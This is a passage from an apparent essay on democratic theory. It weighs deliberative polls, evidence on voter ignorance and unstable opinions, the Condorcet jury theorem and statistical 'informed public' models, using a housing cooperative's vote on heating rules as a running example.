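The manager attributed to Ana a view that nobody had seen her reach, whereas the cooperative's panel of 20 reported what its members thought after discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to run panels of this kind for whole countries. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue that it replaces a thought experiment with a real one. Researchers create good conditions for reasoning and see what happens, instead of stipulating how people would reason under them.

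In a deliberative poll, the organizers poll a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced information, let them discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with each other, and then poll them again. Fishkin's example is from Japan in 2011, when the government was considering replacing state pensions, which current workers pay for, with individual funds that each worker would invest. Before deliberating, 69% of participants supported the change, about the same as in ordinary polls. Afterwards, 29% did. They had realized that they would carry the investment risk themselves, and more of them preferred to raise the consumption tax and strengthen the existing system. According to Fishkin, the government eventually followed the same reasoning.

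### The filter and the mirror

*Virtual Democratic Possibilities* (Fishkin 2000) describes democracies as facing a choice between "debilitated but actual opinion" and "deliberative but counterfactual" opinion. A citizen with one vote in millions has little reason to study an issue like pensions, which leaves the public's actual opinion debilitated. Deliberative opinion is counterfactual because most people never take part in the discussion that would produce it.

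Fishkin traces the choice back to the founding of the United States. James Madison wanted representatives to act as a filter that refined public opinion, while his opponents wanted them to mirror it. Rhode Island put the new Constitution to a referendum in its town meetings. Supporters of the Constitution objected that people in the seaports would never hear or answer the arguments of the country towns, and they wanted a convention where delegates could do both. They boycotted the referendum and the Constitution lost. A convention eventually ratified it, but only after threats of an embargo and of invasion by the neighbouring states, so discussion was not the only reason it passed.

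A deliberative poll is meant to mirror the public, because its participants are chosen by lot, and to filter public opinion, because they deliberate. Fishkin asks which vote we would follow if a jury voted both before and after a trial. Obviously we would follow the second. But the law has already given jurors the power to decide the case, and nobody has given a few hundred people at a weekend meeting the power to decide pension policy.

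A weekend is also far too short for complete reflection. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, describe the goal as "full-consideration" attitudes, those people would hold after giving unlimited thought to unlimited information. They examine the criticism that small groups instead make their members more alike, push them towards an extreme or let some dominate. The political scientists André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg, who favour panels, reply that research on well-run ones finds people responding to information and arguments rather than to group pressure. Even if they are right, the rest of the public has not heard those arguments.

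### Consent from somebody else

Fishkin compares deliberation to informed consent in medicine. Patients should know what they are agreeing to, and he thinks something similar should hold when a whole people gives its consent. The comparison supports informing the public, but it doesn't obviously support consulting a sample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the doctrine replaced "doctor knows best" with the idea that patients are in charge of their own care. If a surgeon explained an operation to 20 randomly chosen patients and 12 agreed to it, he could not then operate on a twenty-first who had heard nothing. He could tell her what the others decided and why, but he would still need her consent.

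The public may be better compared to an unconscious patient. Medical ethicists commonly hold that whoever decides for such a patient should try to choose as he would have chosen, even if another choice would be better for him. On this view, unlike Grill's, doctors should withhold blood from an unconscious Jehovah's Witness if they are certain he would have refused it. Perhaps the public is similarly unable to decide questions that need scientific knowledge, and a deliberative poll shows what it would have chosen. The philosopher Philip Kitcher similarly argues that the research agenda of science should match the one that informed citizens would choose together.

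Keren (2014), in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, rejects the comparison with doctors treating a Jehovah's Witness. When doctors follow the Witness's values to the detriment of his health, the person left worse off is the one who holds those values, but when a government follows an informed majority's values instead of choosing the best policy, some people are left worse off because of values that others hold. Doctors also infer the Witness's choice from commitments they know he has. A deliberative poll is an experiment to find out what people would decide in other circumstances, and its result may not express anything the public is now committed to.

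The panel's verdict may not even follow from what most of its members believe. Suppose three panellists consider whether metering saves gas, and whether the cooperative should adopt it if it does. One accepts both claims and votes for metering. Another accepts only the first and the third accepts only the second, so both vote against it. The panel therefore rejects metering even though a majority accepts each of the two claims that together support it.

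Keren treats what an informed public would decide as evidence about what to do, with no authority of its own. This evidence can be very useful when scientists and the public disagree, because neither side can easily tell whether the public lacks knowledge or has different interests. A panel with the public's interests and something closer to the scientists' knowledge can help them find out. But Keren points out that if policy only had to match the panel's verdict, it would not matter whether everyone else learned their science from Fox News or from *Scientific American*.

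Unlike the unconscious patient, the public is awake, so somebody could inform it and ask. But defenders of raw preferences should be careful about appealing to consent. *Democracy as Uninformed Non-Consent* argues that democracies cannot serve as vehicles of consent at all, and the 45 members who voted for rule B did not consent to A. They did have a share in the decision, though, and a panel's verdict would take that share away from most of them.

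### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, a deliberative democrat, wants citizens to exchange reasons before they decide. But in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) argues that giving panels the power to decide would make a country less democratic. A random sample can claim to speak for the public at first because its members share the public's views. They lose that claim if discussion changes their minds, and an ordinary poll would have been enough if it doesn't. The Japanese panel matched the public at the start and finished 40 points away from it. Lafont calls it "usurpation" to present such a verdict as the voice of the people, and thinks this is harder to spot than a politician's pretence because the panellists began as ordinary citizens.

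If defenders of panels argue only that panels decide better, and no longer claim that they represent anyone, there is little reason to choose members by lot from the public. Experts might decide better still, or the organizers could add some well-informed foreigners and remove people with a stake in the result, as courts do when they select juries. Lafont asks why the public should be allowed to elect governments if its unfiltered views deserve no special consideration.

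The defender could instead say that citizens should trust the panel because its members are like them. Lafont replies that a representative panel includes people like every citizen, and those people disagree with each other. Somebody who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty cannot also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce. A citizen would need to know whether the panel members who share her values had won the argument, and once she has checked that, she is trusting her own judgement.

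Goodin's ingenious answer is that a citizen does not have to follow the panel's majority, because she can look at whether the participants who started with her opinion changed their minds. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, many participants in a deliberative poll arrived opposed to letting parliament choose the president by a two-thirds vote. A large proportion of them came to prefer that method to direct election, because they concluded that only the parties could run a nationwide campaign and that a party hack would probably win. Goodin thinks a viewer who had shared their first opinion could reasonably revise it after seeing them change their minds on television.

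His method works well for Japan. Support fell from 69% to 29%, so at least 40 of every 69 initial supporters (58%) changed their minds. A supporter who did not take part could conclude that she would probably have changed hers too.

For Ana, however, the best guess from these small numbers is that she would have stuck with A, contrary to the panel's verdict, because only three of the 11 panellists who started out favouring A switched to B. If all 55 of A's supporters switched at the same rate, 15 would move and B would win by 60 to 40. The panel could therefore be exactly right about the membership as a whole but wrong about 40 of the 55 people whose votes it would override.

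### When deference is blind

Lafont argues that empowered panels demand blind deference, and much of the dispute with her critics is about what "blind" means. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) distinguishes three senses. Deference is politically blind if a person has no reason to expect the decisions she would make herself, given her own values and aims, if she looked into the matter. It is reflectively blind if she has no reason for choosing this guide over others, and informationally blind if she knows nothing about the issue. Lafont objects only to political blindness. Someone who knows nothing about fishing quotas can still exercise political control by following an environmental group whose aims she shares.

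Goodin thinks deference isn't blind when people use their own judgement to decide whom to follow, as passengers on a sinking ship do when they obey the captain. He describes a citizen who has studied a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person her way more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly, since she expects decisions that match her values. Goodin's next citizen has read Estlund and defers to majorities because they are likely to be correct. Lafont thinks this citizen is politically blind, however good her reasons, because a correct decision might clash with everything she cares about.

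Goodin replies that the citizen may care most about being correct. Lafont answers that people cannot make a conclusion their own without knowing the reasons for it. If a majority approves gene editing in human embryos, the citizen needs to know whether it did so because editing is harmless or because the benefits outweigh the risks, since each reason has different consequences for her other beliefs. This standard is demanding, and most people accept much of what their doctors tell them without meeting it. Lafont allows that such deference may be beneficial but denies that it is self-government, even if people freely choose it. By her standard, members who voted to be bound by the manager's estimates would resemble citizens who elect a dictator they can later dismiss.

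Other critics think Lafont asks too much of busy people. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest that citizens who have no view on an issue could take a panel's advice when they vote. Bächtiger and Goldberg add, as rules of thumb, that citizens need not investigate further if 70% of a panel confirms what they were already inclined to think, but should look at the arguments if the panel contradicts them or splits 52 to 48. There is some evidence that people are willing to trust panels. In a survey in Northern Ireland, James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that people were more willing to accept a citizens' assembly's conclusions if they saw its members as like them, even after accounting for whether they liked the outcome. But respondents also wanted enough members who shared their own position on the issue, which is closer to Lafont's view than to blind trust.

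Lafont does not object to most of Bächtiger and Goldberg's advice, since a citizen who follows it is still using her own opinions. She worries about voters who have no opinion and copy the panel. Suppose a proposal would have won a referendum with 65%, but these voters raise its share to 80%. Opponents of the proposal would then face what looks like overwhelming public support, although part of it came from people who had never considered the question. This objection is persuasive, but it also applies to voters who copy a newspaper or a relative, and someone who defends counting preferences as they are would count those votes too.

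### Bringing everyone else along

Lafont does want people to revise their raw preferences, but she wants everyone to have the chance to do so. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a country where mild sentences work well, but an offender who was spared prison commits a horrific crime and politicians whip up demands for harsher punishment. Pettit would therefore hand sentencing policy to a commission that included ordinary citizens. Lafont replies that this leaves the public as easy to inflame as before. She argues that in most of Europe no amount of agitation would bring back the death penalty, because an overwhelming majority has settled against it. Her example shows that settled opinion resists manipulation, but not that public discussion settled it.

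She would use panels to start arguments among the public. If a panel adopts a minority's view, the minority can cite the panel's conclusion to the majority. If the panel agrees with the majority and the government still does nothing, deliberation strengthens the case for the public's existing preference, because politicians can no longer say that people don't understand the issue. Background checks on American gun sales are such a case, and she reports that 85% of the population support them.

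Fishkin objects that Lafont has no plan for getting most people to deliberate. She relies on citizens' right to challenge laws in court, but he thinks the share who ever do so may be as tiny as the share who sit on panels. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which the state would pay citizens to meet in gatherings of about 500, divided into groups of a dozen or so. Lafont accepts that idea, and Fishkin says most of their disagreement would disappear if nearly everyone took part. Until then, he regards panels as second-best. Lafont answers that having a few people decide and the rest obey brings a country no closer to governing itself.

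Lafont therefore sides with the defender of raw preferences against letting a panel stand in for the public. "Democracies are stuck with the people they have," she writes, though she allows a panel to try to persuade them. She does not think that whatever the public currently wants is good enough, and she denies that a minority must accept a decision as legitimate merely because more people voted for it, particularly when basic rights are at stake. The cooperative could send all 100 members the panel's reasons, including those of the eight who stayed with A, and give them a week to argue before they vote. If it had to decide tonight, it could not, under Lafont's argument, replace the members' 55 to 45 split with the panel's 12 to 8, but her argument would not show the 45 that the other side had thought hard enough.

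## What voters know, how stable their opinions are and whether errors cancel

The 45 members who lost the vote might ask how much the other 55 knew about heating. Nobody has tested the cooperative's members, but pollsters have asked Americans factual questions about politics since the mid-twentieth century and found that many know little about it.

Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter collected over 2,000 questions, spanning about 50 years, that tested what Americans knew about politics. Delli Carpini (2005) reports in *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics* that only four in ten of these questions were answered correctly by more than half of respondents. On a separate 50-question quiz, a national sample of adults averaged about 50%, but the best-informed 30% got more than seven in ten right and the least-informed 30% only about one in four. Most people knew what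 a veto was and that the Constitution guaranteed trial by jury. Most did not know the unemployment rate or how much of the federal budget went on defence. Delli Carpini calls the average American poorly informed but not uninformed, and finds that this had hardly changed in 50 years despite a great expansion of schooling.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin takes a gloomier view of similar figures. In the National Election Study of 2000, respondents answered an average of 14.4 out of 31 questions correctly, but many of the questions had only three possible answers. About a quarter did no better than chance.

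### Recognizing the news and understanding the economy

Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, tested whether people recognize the main political news. Each month, journalists chose the three most important stories about the federal government from Reuters reports. The researchers mixed these with three false stories, which had either circulated widely or been made up by the journalists, and rewarded respondents who picked out the three true ones. After 11 monthly surveys with 15,000 participants, they estimated that 82% of Americans would choose the true story from a typical pair of one true and one false, but that only about 47% would be confident enough to give odds of nine to one on it. Another 3% would give those odds on the false story, and the other half would not be that sure of either.

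Partisans were only about two percentage points more likely to pick a true story that flattered their own side than one that embarrassed it. But an older, richer, college-educated white man was 18 points more likely to pick the true story than a younger, poorer, nonwhite woman without a college degree. Undecided voters, who may settle a close election, also did worse than people who had made up their minds.

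This evidence reflects better on voters' knowledge than the quizzes do, but it covers only whether people know that something happened. As Angelucci told the American Economic Association, people who agree about the facts still "draw completely different conclusions" from them.

Voters seem to do worse when they have to judge a policy's effects. In 1996 researchers asked 1,510 ordinary Americans and 250 professional economists the same questions about the economy. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the survey in a paper for the Mercatus Center. His *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (2002) found many systematic differences between the two groups and rejected the idea that economists simply believe what is convenient for people like themselves. Economists' politics did not explain the gap either. The two groups did agree a little about which problems were serious. Caplan's *A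 Deeper Look at Economic Bias* compares their average ratings of 18 possible economic problems and finds a correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

In a later comparison, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found an average gap of 35 percentage points between economists and the public. According to Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else*, about three quarters of the public thought a "Buy American" policy was good for manufacturing employment, but only 11% of the economists did.

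These gaps are evidence of public error only if the economists are right. They probably are right about the number of jobs, since they have studied the question and most voters haven't. But someone could accept their estimate and still want the policy because she cares about keeping a particular factory open, and economists have no special knowledge of how much that should matter to her.

### Why voters do not look things up

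The usual explanation is rational ignorance, the theory that people don't study politics because one vote almost never changes the result. In Reason's *A Flawed Attack on "Libertarian Elitism" About Voter Ignorance*, Somin puts the chance of deciding an American presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. If the better candidate's victory would be worth $60,000 to a voter, her vote is worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she would gain more by spending the time researching a purchase such as a washing machine. Boskin and Rivers (2024) find in *Policy Knowledge in the Public* that voters' knowledge of policy debates is thin and often confused, and they also regard this as partly inevitable.

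The calculation changes for a voter who cares about other people. If she expects the better candidate to leave each of 330 million Americans $100 better off, the same tiny chance is worth $550 to the country, which might justify a few evenings of reading. So the theory works best for voters who think mainly of themselves or who never do the calculation.

Somin wants governments to decide less, rather than experts to have more votes. People could then make more decisions for themselves by moving house or changing supplier, where they have a better reason to find out what they are choosing. This would leave fewer decisions to a raw count of votes without altering anyone's ballot.

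Quizzes may also make voters look more ignorant than they are, because an interviewer takes people by surprise and gives them no reason to try hard. Prior and Lupia (2006), in *What Citizens Know Depends on How You Ask Them*, put 14 questions to more than 1,200 Americans. They offered a random half of the sample a dollar for each correct answer. They also gave a random half 24 hours to finish instead of a minute per question. These changes raised the number of correct answers by 11% to 24%, and extra time helped more than money. Somebody who would have got five right would get about six.

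The gain is modest, but the people who could find answers in a day were not the same people who could answer on the spot. Voters have weeks to look things up, so the ordinary quiz partly tests the wrong skill. Prior and Lupia compare the voter with a lecturer who can't say what share of the vote John Kerry won in Kansas but knows where to find it. If Somin is right about incentives, though, voters may never look up the answers they could find.

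Lupia has also criticized how researchers mark survey answers. In one survey, people who identified Tony Blair as the prime minister of the United Kingdom got no credit. Caplan, who tells the story in *How Arthur Lupia Changed My Mind*, thinks such mistakes hurt Lupia's case. Because of bad marking, researchers count some well-informed people as ignorant, which makes the two groups' opinions look more alike than they are. If researchers still find that knowledge changes people's opinions, its true effect is probably larger than they report.

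### People who answer differently the second time

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse cast doubt on whether voters who know few facts at least know what they want. He studied a panel of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's earlier answers predicted their later ones so poorly that many seemed to be answering almost at random. Converse called these answers nonattitudes. People may give them to be helpful, or to avoid looking ignorant.

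*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to the people who compare a chatbot's answers during training. They have to choose even when they may have no preference, such as between two routine greetings. But the paper acknowledges that choosing between two actual answers is sometimes easier than giving an opinion on an abstract question.

Other researchers have blamed poor survey questions for the instability. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, tested both explanations by asking people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone tossed a coin. Better wording made no clear difference. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people make decisions. PPC Land's *Harvard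 finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* describes one of their experiments, in which they told people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better one for them. When asked to choose between A and B four times, 45% chose B at least once.

The 23% could come from two different publics. In one, 46% of people answer at random and the rest never change their answers, which is close to Converse's theory. In the other, everybody has a real preference but gives the opposite answer about 13% of the time. King favours something like the second, concluding in *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics* that people have stable preferences but make errors when they report them.

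If he is right, a large electorate will still choose what most people want. If 55% prefer A, slips on both sides will reduce A's share only to about 54%. Slips are more likely to change the result in the cooperative because it is small. If its ballots were as noisy as those surveys, B would win about one time in nine even though members preferred A by 55 to 45. But people in the surveys were much more consistent when they had six seconds to answer than when they had two, so members who have a week to think should make fewer slips.

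Freeder, Lenz and Turney give Converse more support in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*. They averaged each person's answers to four economic policy questions, which should remove much of the random error, and compared the 1972 and 1976 averages. The correlation between the two averages was 0.88 among people who knew which presidential candidate was more liberal on each of the four issues, but only 0.36 among those who didn't know this for any of them. They estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

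The disagreement is partly about time, since people can have a definite preference today and change it for good reasons over four years. But that doesn't explain why people who knew the candidates' positions changed so much less. Their views, though, were stable mainly when they agreed with their party, and some of them may simply have taken those stable views from the party.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

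The wording of a question can also change the answer. In three experiments in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked random groups of Americans about a communist who wanted to give a speech. Between 44% and 48% would "not allow" the speech, but about half as many would "forbid" it. *Is "Popular Rule" Possible?* (Bartels, 2003) reports a larger gap from the 1980s, when 20% to 25% of Americans said the country spent too little on "welfare" and 63% to 65% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor".

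The political scientist Larry Bartels concludes that citizens have attitudes but not preferences. Their feelings about communists, free speech and poverty are real, but they don't give them a settled ranking of policies. The wording of a question affects which feelings come to mind. If that is true of most people on most issues, they have no raw preferences for a vote to count.

The experiments support a weaker conclusion. If "forbid" made some people more lenient and nobody less lenient, it changed the answers of about 23% of the public, and the other 77% would have answered both questions the same way. Neither wording produced a majority for stopping the speech. On welfare, Bartels thinks the two phrases refer to the same programmes, but the interviewers did not say so. A respondent could want to help the poor and mistakenly believe that "welfare" mostly goes to people who aren't poor.

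In another of Bartels's examples, from 1950, 36% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the country. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Many of these people may have had a definite preference for treating both sides alike, but needed the first question to see that it applied. Bartels suspects that most observers would consider the second result more legitimate. But he asks which other considerations the interviewers should then have raised, since they could not raise them all. The cooperative's two statisticians had the same difficulty with the neighbours' bills.

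A 1997 referendum in Houston is harder to dismiss. Polls suggested that voters would agree to ban "preferential treatment", as Californians had done the year before. The city council instead asked whether to ban affirmative action in city contracting and hiring, and voters said no by 55% to 45%, although the legal effect would have been the same. Nobody can be certain how the other vote would have gone. But a switch by just over 5% of voters would have changed the result, so the wording could have decided it even if nearly everyone else had a firm preference.

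Bartels's argument doesn't help people who want to replace raw preferences with better ones either, because they also have to put a question to their panel or model. Bartels doubts that a few days of discussion with Fishkin's moderators would reconcile "forbidding" with "not allowing". A group that wants to count raw preferences can at least check how much the wording matters. The cooperative could try two versions on random halves of its members and, if they produced different winners, tell everybody before the real vote.

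### Following a party or a neighbour

Voters can make up for some of what they don't know by using shortcuts. The most familiar is the party label, which lets a voter guess how an unknown candidate will act in office. The label works best when the parties clearly differ, and many people notice when the parties start to diverge. In 1956 and 1960, when both American parties had mixed records on race, about 20% of the public thought the Democrats were more liberal on federal aid to minorities and about 20% thought the Republicans were. By 1964 and 1968, after the parties moved apart, Delli Carpini reports that between 50% and 60% named the Democrats. The label was still a poor guide to that issue for the 40% or more who did not.

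Another shortcut is to judge the government by how things have gone, but this works only if voters know who was in charge. Somin reports that just after the 2002 congressional elections, only about 32% of Americans knew that the Republicans had controlled the House. In his article for Reason, he adds that voters punish incumbents for droughts and reward them for local sports wins.

People can also copy somebody better informed. Converse discussed the idea that most of the public takes its cues from a few such opinion leaders. This helps a voter only if the leader wants roughly what she wants. If Ana copied a neighbour who had read every meter in the building, she would benefit from his knowledge, but if he is out all day, she might also vote without considering how cold the building gets during the day.

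### When mistakes cancel

Even if most voters know nothing and take no cues from anyone, their mistakes may cancel out. Suppose 10% of voters are informed and all back A, while the other 90% vote at random. The random votes split evenly and give each side 45%, so A wins with 55%. A would also have won if only the informed had voted. People who write about elections call this the miracle of aggregation.

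The argument that errors cancel needs a large electorate, because random votes often split unevenly in a small one. If 90 of the cooperative's 100 members voted at random and the other 10 voted for A, A would win outright only about 83% of the time.

It also depends on the uninformed not leaning too far the wrong way. If they divide 60 to 40 against A, they give A only 36% of the total vote, and A loses with 46% even after adding the informed 10%. B wins once its share of the uninformed passes about 55.6%. Caplan (2007) makes this objection in *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters*, and his survey evidence suggests that errors about economics do lean one way. If the economists are right about "Buy American" policies, three quarters of the public are wrong in the same direction. The effects of wording don't cancel either, since everybody reads the same ballot paper. However, Angelucci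 and Prat's figures imply that the majority will usually be right about whether a major event happened.

The jury theorem, Condorcet's result about majorities and factual questions, puts a figure on how reliable a majority is when there are two possible answers. Suppose an odd number *n* of voters each have the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

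P(n) = Σ C(n,k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways of choosing *k* voters from *n*. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. As the electorate grows, the probability rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half, and falls towards 0 if *p* is below it.

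With 10,001 voters and *p* = 0.51, the average number of correct votes is about 5,101. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically is from its average, is √(10,001 × 0.51 × 0.49), or about 50. The majority is right if at least 5,001 voters are. That threshold is two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If *p* is 0.49, it is right about 2% of the time.

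| Number of voters | Majority right if p = 0.51 | Majority right if p = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

A difference of two percentage points in individual competence therefore separates an electorate that is almost always right from one that is almost always wrong, and no survey could measure competence that precisely across the questions governments face. Shortcuts also weaken the theorem, because people who follow the same leader make the same mistakes. If the 10,001 voters copied 101 opinion leaders with equal followings, the majority would be right only about 58% of the time, the same as if only 101 people had voted.

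Cato (2025), in *Rational Incompetence of Voters*, shows that even reasonable people with accurate information can be more likely to be wrong than right if their evidence is asymmetric. Suppose a town's water is as likely to be contaminated as safe, and each resident tests one glass. The test is positive for 40% of glasses if the water is contaminated and for 10% if it is safe. A resident with a negative result should conclude that the water is probably safe, since negative results are more common when it is. But if the water is contaminated, 60% of residents will get a negative result, and the town will vote that its water is safe. If the residents compared results before voting, they would see that 40% of the tests were positive and realize that the water is contaminated.

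### Which defences need competent voters

The epistemic case for democracy depends on voters being right more often than not and making fairly independent mistakes. Caplan's evidence is a serious problem for that case on economic policy, but it does not show that voters are wrong about everything.

Horn's defence of counting wishes requires voters to know much less. By his standard, somebody who failed every political quiz could still vote correctly, as long as her vote reflected her attitude at the time. But she must have an attitude towards the options on the ballot, so the work of Converse and Bartels threatens Horn's theory more than any evidence of ignorance does.

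Mill's argument that people know their own situation best depends on a kind of knowledge that political quizzes hardly measure. A member who can't name her senator still knows when her flat is cold. But she also has to know how each rule would affect her, and Ana got that wrong. Mill's other argument, that people are entitled to make their own choices, doesn't require competence, but he did not extend it to votes that bind other people.

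Przeworski's minimalist argument requires only that elections show the losers roughly how many people oppose them, which elections can do equally well whether or not voters are informed. Dowding, another minimalist, hopes that elections will remove bad politicians somewhat more often than good ones. For that, voters need some idea of who is responsible for what, and the 2002 survey suggests that many don't have it.

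A defender who distrusts whoever would correct the votes can accept nearly all the evidence that voters are ignorant. She only has to show that the corrector would probably do worse, or that the members could not stop him if he did. Cato's argument helps her a little, because it applies to experts too. 10,001 chemists who each tested one glass and voted without comparing results would make the same mistake as the residents. She still has to say how much harm the voters' ignorance does, and quiz scores don't measure how many voters would vote differently if they knew more.

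## Estimating what an informed public would want

Political scientists use a statistical model to estimate how many people would change their minds if they knew more about politics. They ask a sample of people what they want, test what they know about politics, and estimate how everyone would have answered if they had scored perfectly on the test. The difference between the estimated and actual answers is called an information effect. The cooperative's manager made a crude estimate of the same kind for Ana.

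The model is supposed to keep everybody in the count and change only what they know. Counting only the people who do well on the test would be simpler, but they are not typical of the public, so their answers would partly show what older and richer people want.

### How the simulation works

Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) sets out the method in *The case for modelled democracy* and would even use it to decide elections. The method starts with a survey that records each person's preferred policy, demographic details and score on a short political quiz. A statistician then fits a logistic regression to estimate how likely a person is to support a policy, given her details and score.

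Let *k* be her knowledge, from 0 for no correct answers to 1 for full marks, and let *x* be 0 or 1 depending on which of two groups she belongs to. The model is

log-odds of support = a + bx + ck + dxk.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that she supports the policy divided by the probability that she doesn't, so zero means an even chance. The regression finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that best fit the survey. The last term allows knowledge to make more difference in one group than in the other. To turn log-odds back into a probability, the statistician uses

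p(x, k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + ck + dxk)).

She then leaves each person's *x* alone, sets everybody's *k* to 1, and averages the results over all *N* people:

informed support = (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ, 1).

In an invented example, group L is 60% of the public and has a knowledge score of 0.4, and its log-odds of support are −0.4 + 1.2k. Group H is the other 40%, with a score of 0.8 and log-odds of −0.4 + 0.2k. (Everyone in a group has the same score here to keep the sums short. In a real survey the scores vary within each group, and the regression needs that variation to estimate the effect of knowledge.)

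| | Share of public | Knowledge now | Support now | Support if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group L | 60% | 0.4 | 52.0% | 69.0% |
| Group H | 40% | 0.8 | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.56 | 48.8% | 59.4% |

The information effect is 10.6 points, enough to turn a minority into a majority. The better-informed group, H, mostly opposes the policy, yet the model predicts that informing everyone would make it more popular. This is because the model compares more and less knowledgeable people within group L, rather than giving group L the opinions of group H. But if hardly anyone in group L scores above 0.7, the 69% is a guess based on very little data.

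### What the models have found

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the method to American election surveys from 1988 and 1992. He found that the public could look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. In a later book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), he found that full information moved collective opinion by an average of 6.5 percentage points and individual opinions by 12.8.

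The collective figure is smaller because individual shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. If group H's support had fallen by 10 points instead of rising by one, the average person would have moved by 14.2 points, but the public as a whole would have moved by only 6.2.

The informed public that Althaus estimated was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on moral questions and on how much government should do. In a choice between two options, a shift of 6.5 points can reverse the result only if the winner had less than 56.5% support. Many issues are that close, and Althaus found that the correction changed collective preferences on nearly half of the questions about governance.

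Full information seems less likely to change who wins an election. Ahlstrom-Vij (2024) collects several studies of this in *Political Knowledge*. Bartels estimated that Democratic presidential candidates did almost two points better, and incumbents almost five points better, than they would have done with a fully informed electorate, but the same candidate would have won each of the six elections he studied. Similar models suggest that full information would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. These effects are too large for party labels and voters' other shortcuts to be working perfectly, but the shortcuts usually seem good enough to produce the same winner.

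The 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union may have been close enough for knowledge to matter. The British Election Study interviewed 2,194 people in 2017 and asked them six factual questions. Ahlstrom-Vij dropped two questions that were too easy and excluded everyone with incomplete answers, which left a sample of 1,467. Of the voters in this sample, 49.4% had chosen Remain. In the model, Remain's share rose to 54.5% when everyone's knowledge was set to the maximum. Remain actually got 48.1% in the referendum, so a shift of that size would have reversed the result.

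When Ahlstrom-Vij repeated the exercise with a 2019 survey of 30,842 people, he found a shift towards Remain of 4.3 points. The shift rose to 6.5 points when he left out 431 people whose votes the model had predicted especially badly. Checking whether a few odd cases distort a result is sensible, but these were voters who did not vote as people like them usually do, and Ana might have been one of them if she had been surveyed.

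Caplan, who has used the method, warns in *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* that the statistical error term may really be "person-specific preferences". He thinks this matters less in politics than in shopping, because everyone has to live with the same policy, and it is enough to know how knowledge would change the overall distribution of opinion. So the model, like the panel, could be right about the cooperative as a whole but still misjudge what Ana would want.

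### What a quiz score stands for

Setting *k* to 1 treats everybody as having full marks on the quiz, but it isn't obvious what else they would gain. A British quiz might include questions on whether the House of Commons has more than 100 members, or whether the Liberal Democrats favour proportional representation. Arthur Lupia has objected that such questions reflect what academics and journalists care about, and that nobody has shown that voters need the answers.

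Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the quiz works like a medical test. A voter doesn't need to know the size of the House of Commons, but someone who does has probably been following politics and knows a lot of other things too. Quizzes with as few as five questions identify such people about as well as longer ones.

This is a good defence of the quiz as a measurement, but the simulation also changes the score. Altering a thermometer's reading does not cure a fever, and nobody thinks that British voters would have changed their minds about Europe on learning how many MPs there are. If the model predicts anything real, it predicts what people would want if they had also acquired everything that usually comes with a high score, including years of interest in politics. Ahlstrom-Vij more or less accepts this. He argues that a deliberative poll does not necessarily make people informed in the relevant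 sense, because that also takes habits of thought that nobody acquires in a couple of days. But then the estimate is about what Ana would want if she had lived rather differently, not what she would want after reading her meter.

People can also get full marks on a test of general political knowledge without knowing the facts that matter most to a particular policy. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), the political scientist Martin Gilens studied such facts, including whether crime is rising and how much of the federal budget goes on foreign aid. In his experiments, giving these facts to a random group of respondents changed their views. Measures of general knowledge did not capture this effect, which was largest among the people with the most general knowledge. Someone who counts as fully informed in the model may therefore still change her mind about foreign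 aid when she learns how little it costs.

The same information may also affect people differently. Panish (2025), in *Informed or Overwhelmed?*, argues that earlier research failed to separate information from cognitive ability. Among people with low ability, those who consumed more political information had less coherent and less stable opinions, mostly on fairly technical issues. If most high scorers in a survey find such issues easy, the model may predict clear opinions for people whom the same information would only confuse.

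### Causes the model leaves out

People who know more about politics may want different things from people who know less, for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. Suppose 40 of the cooperative's 100 members have read their meters, and 24 of them favour rule B, while only 21 of the other 60 do. A model that compared the two groups would predict 60% support for B if everybody read their meters.

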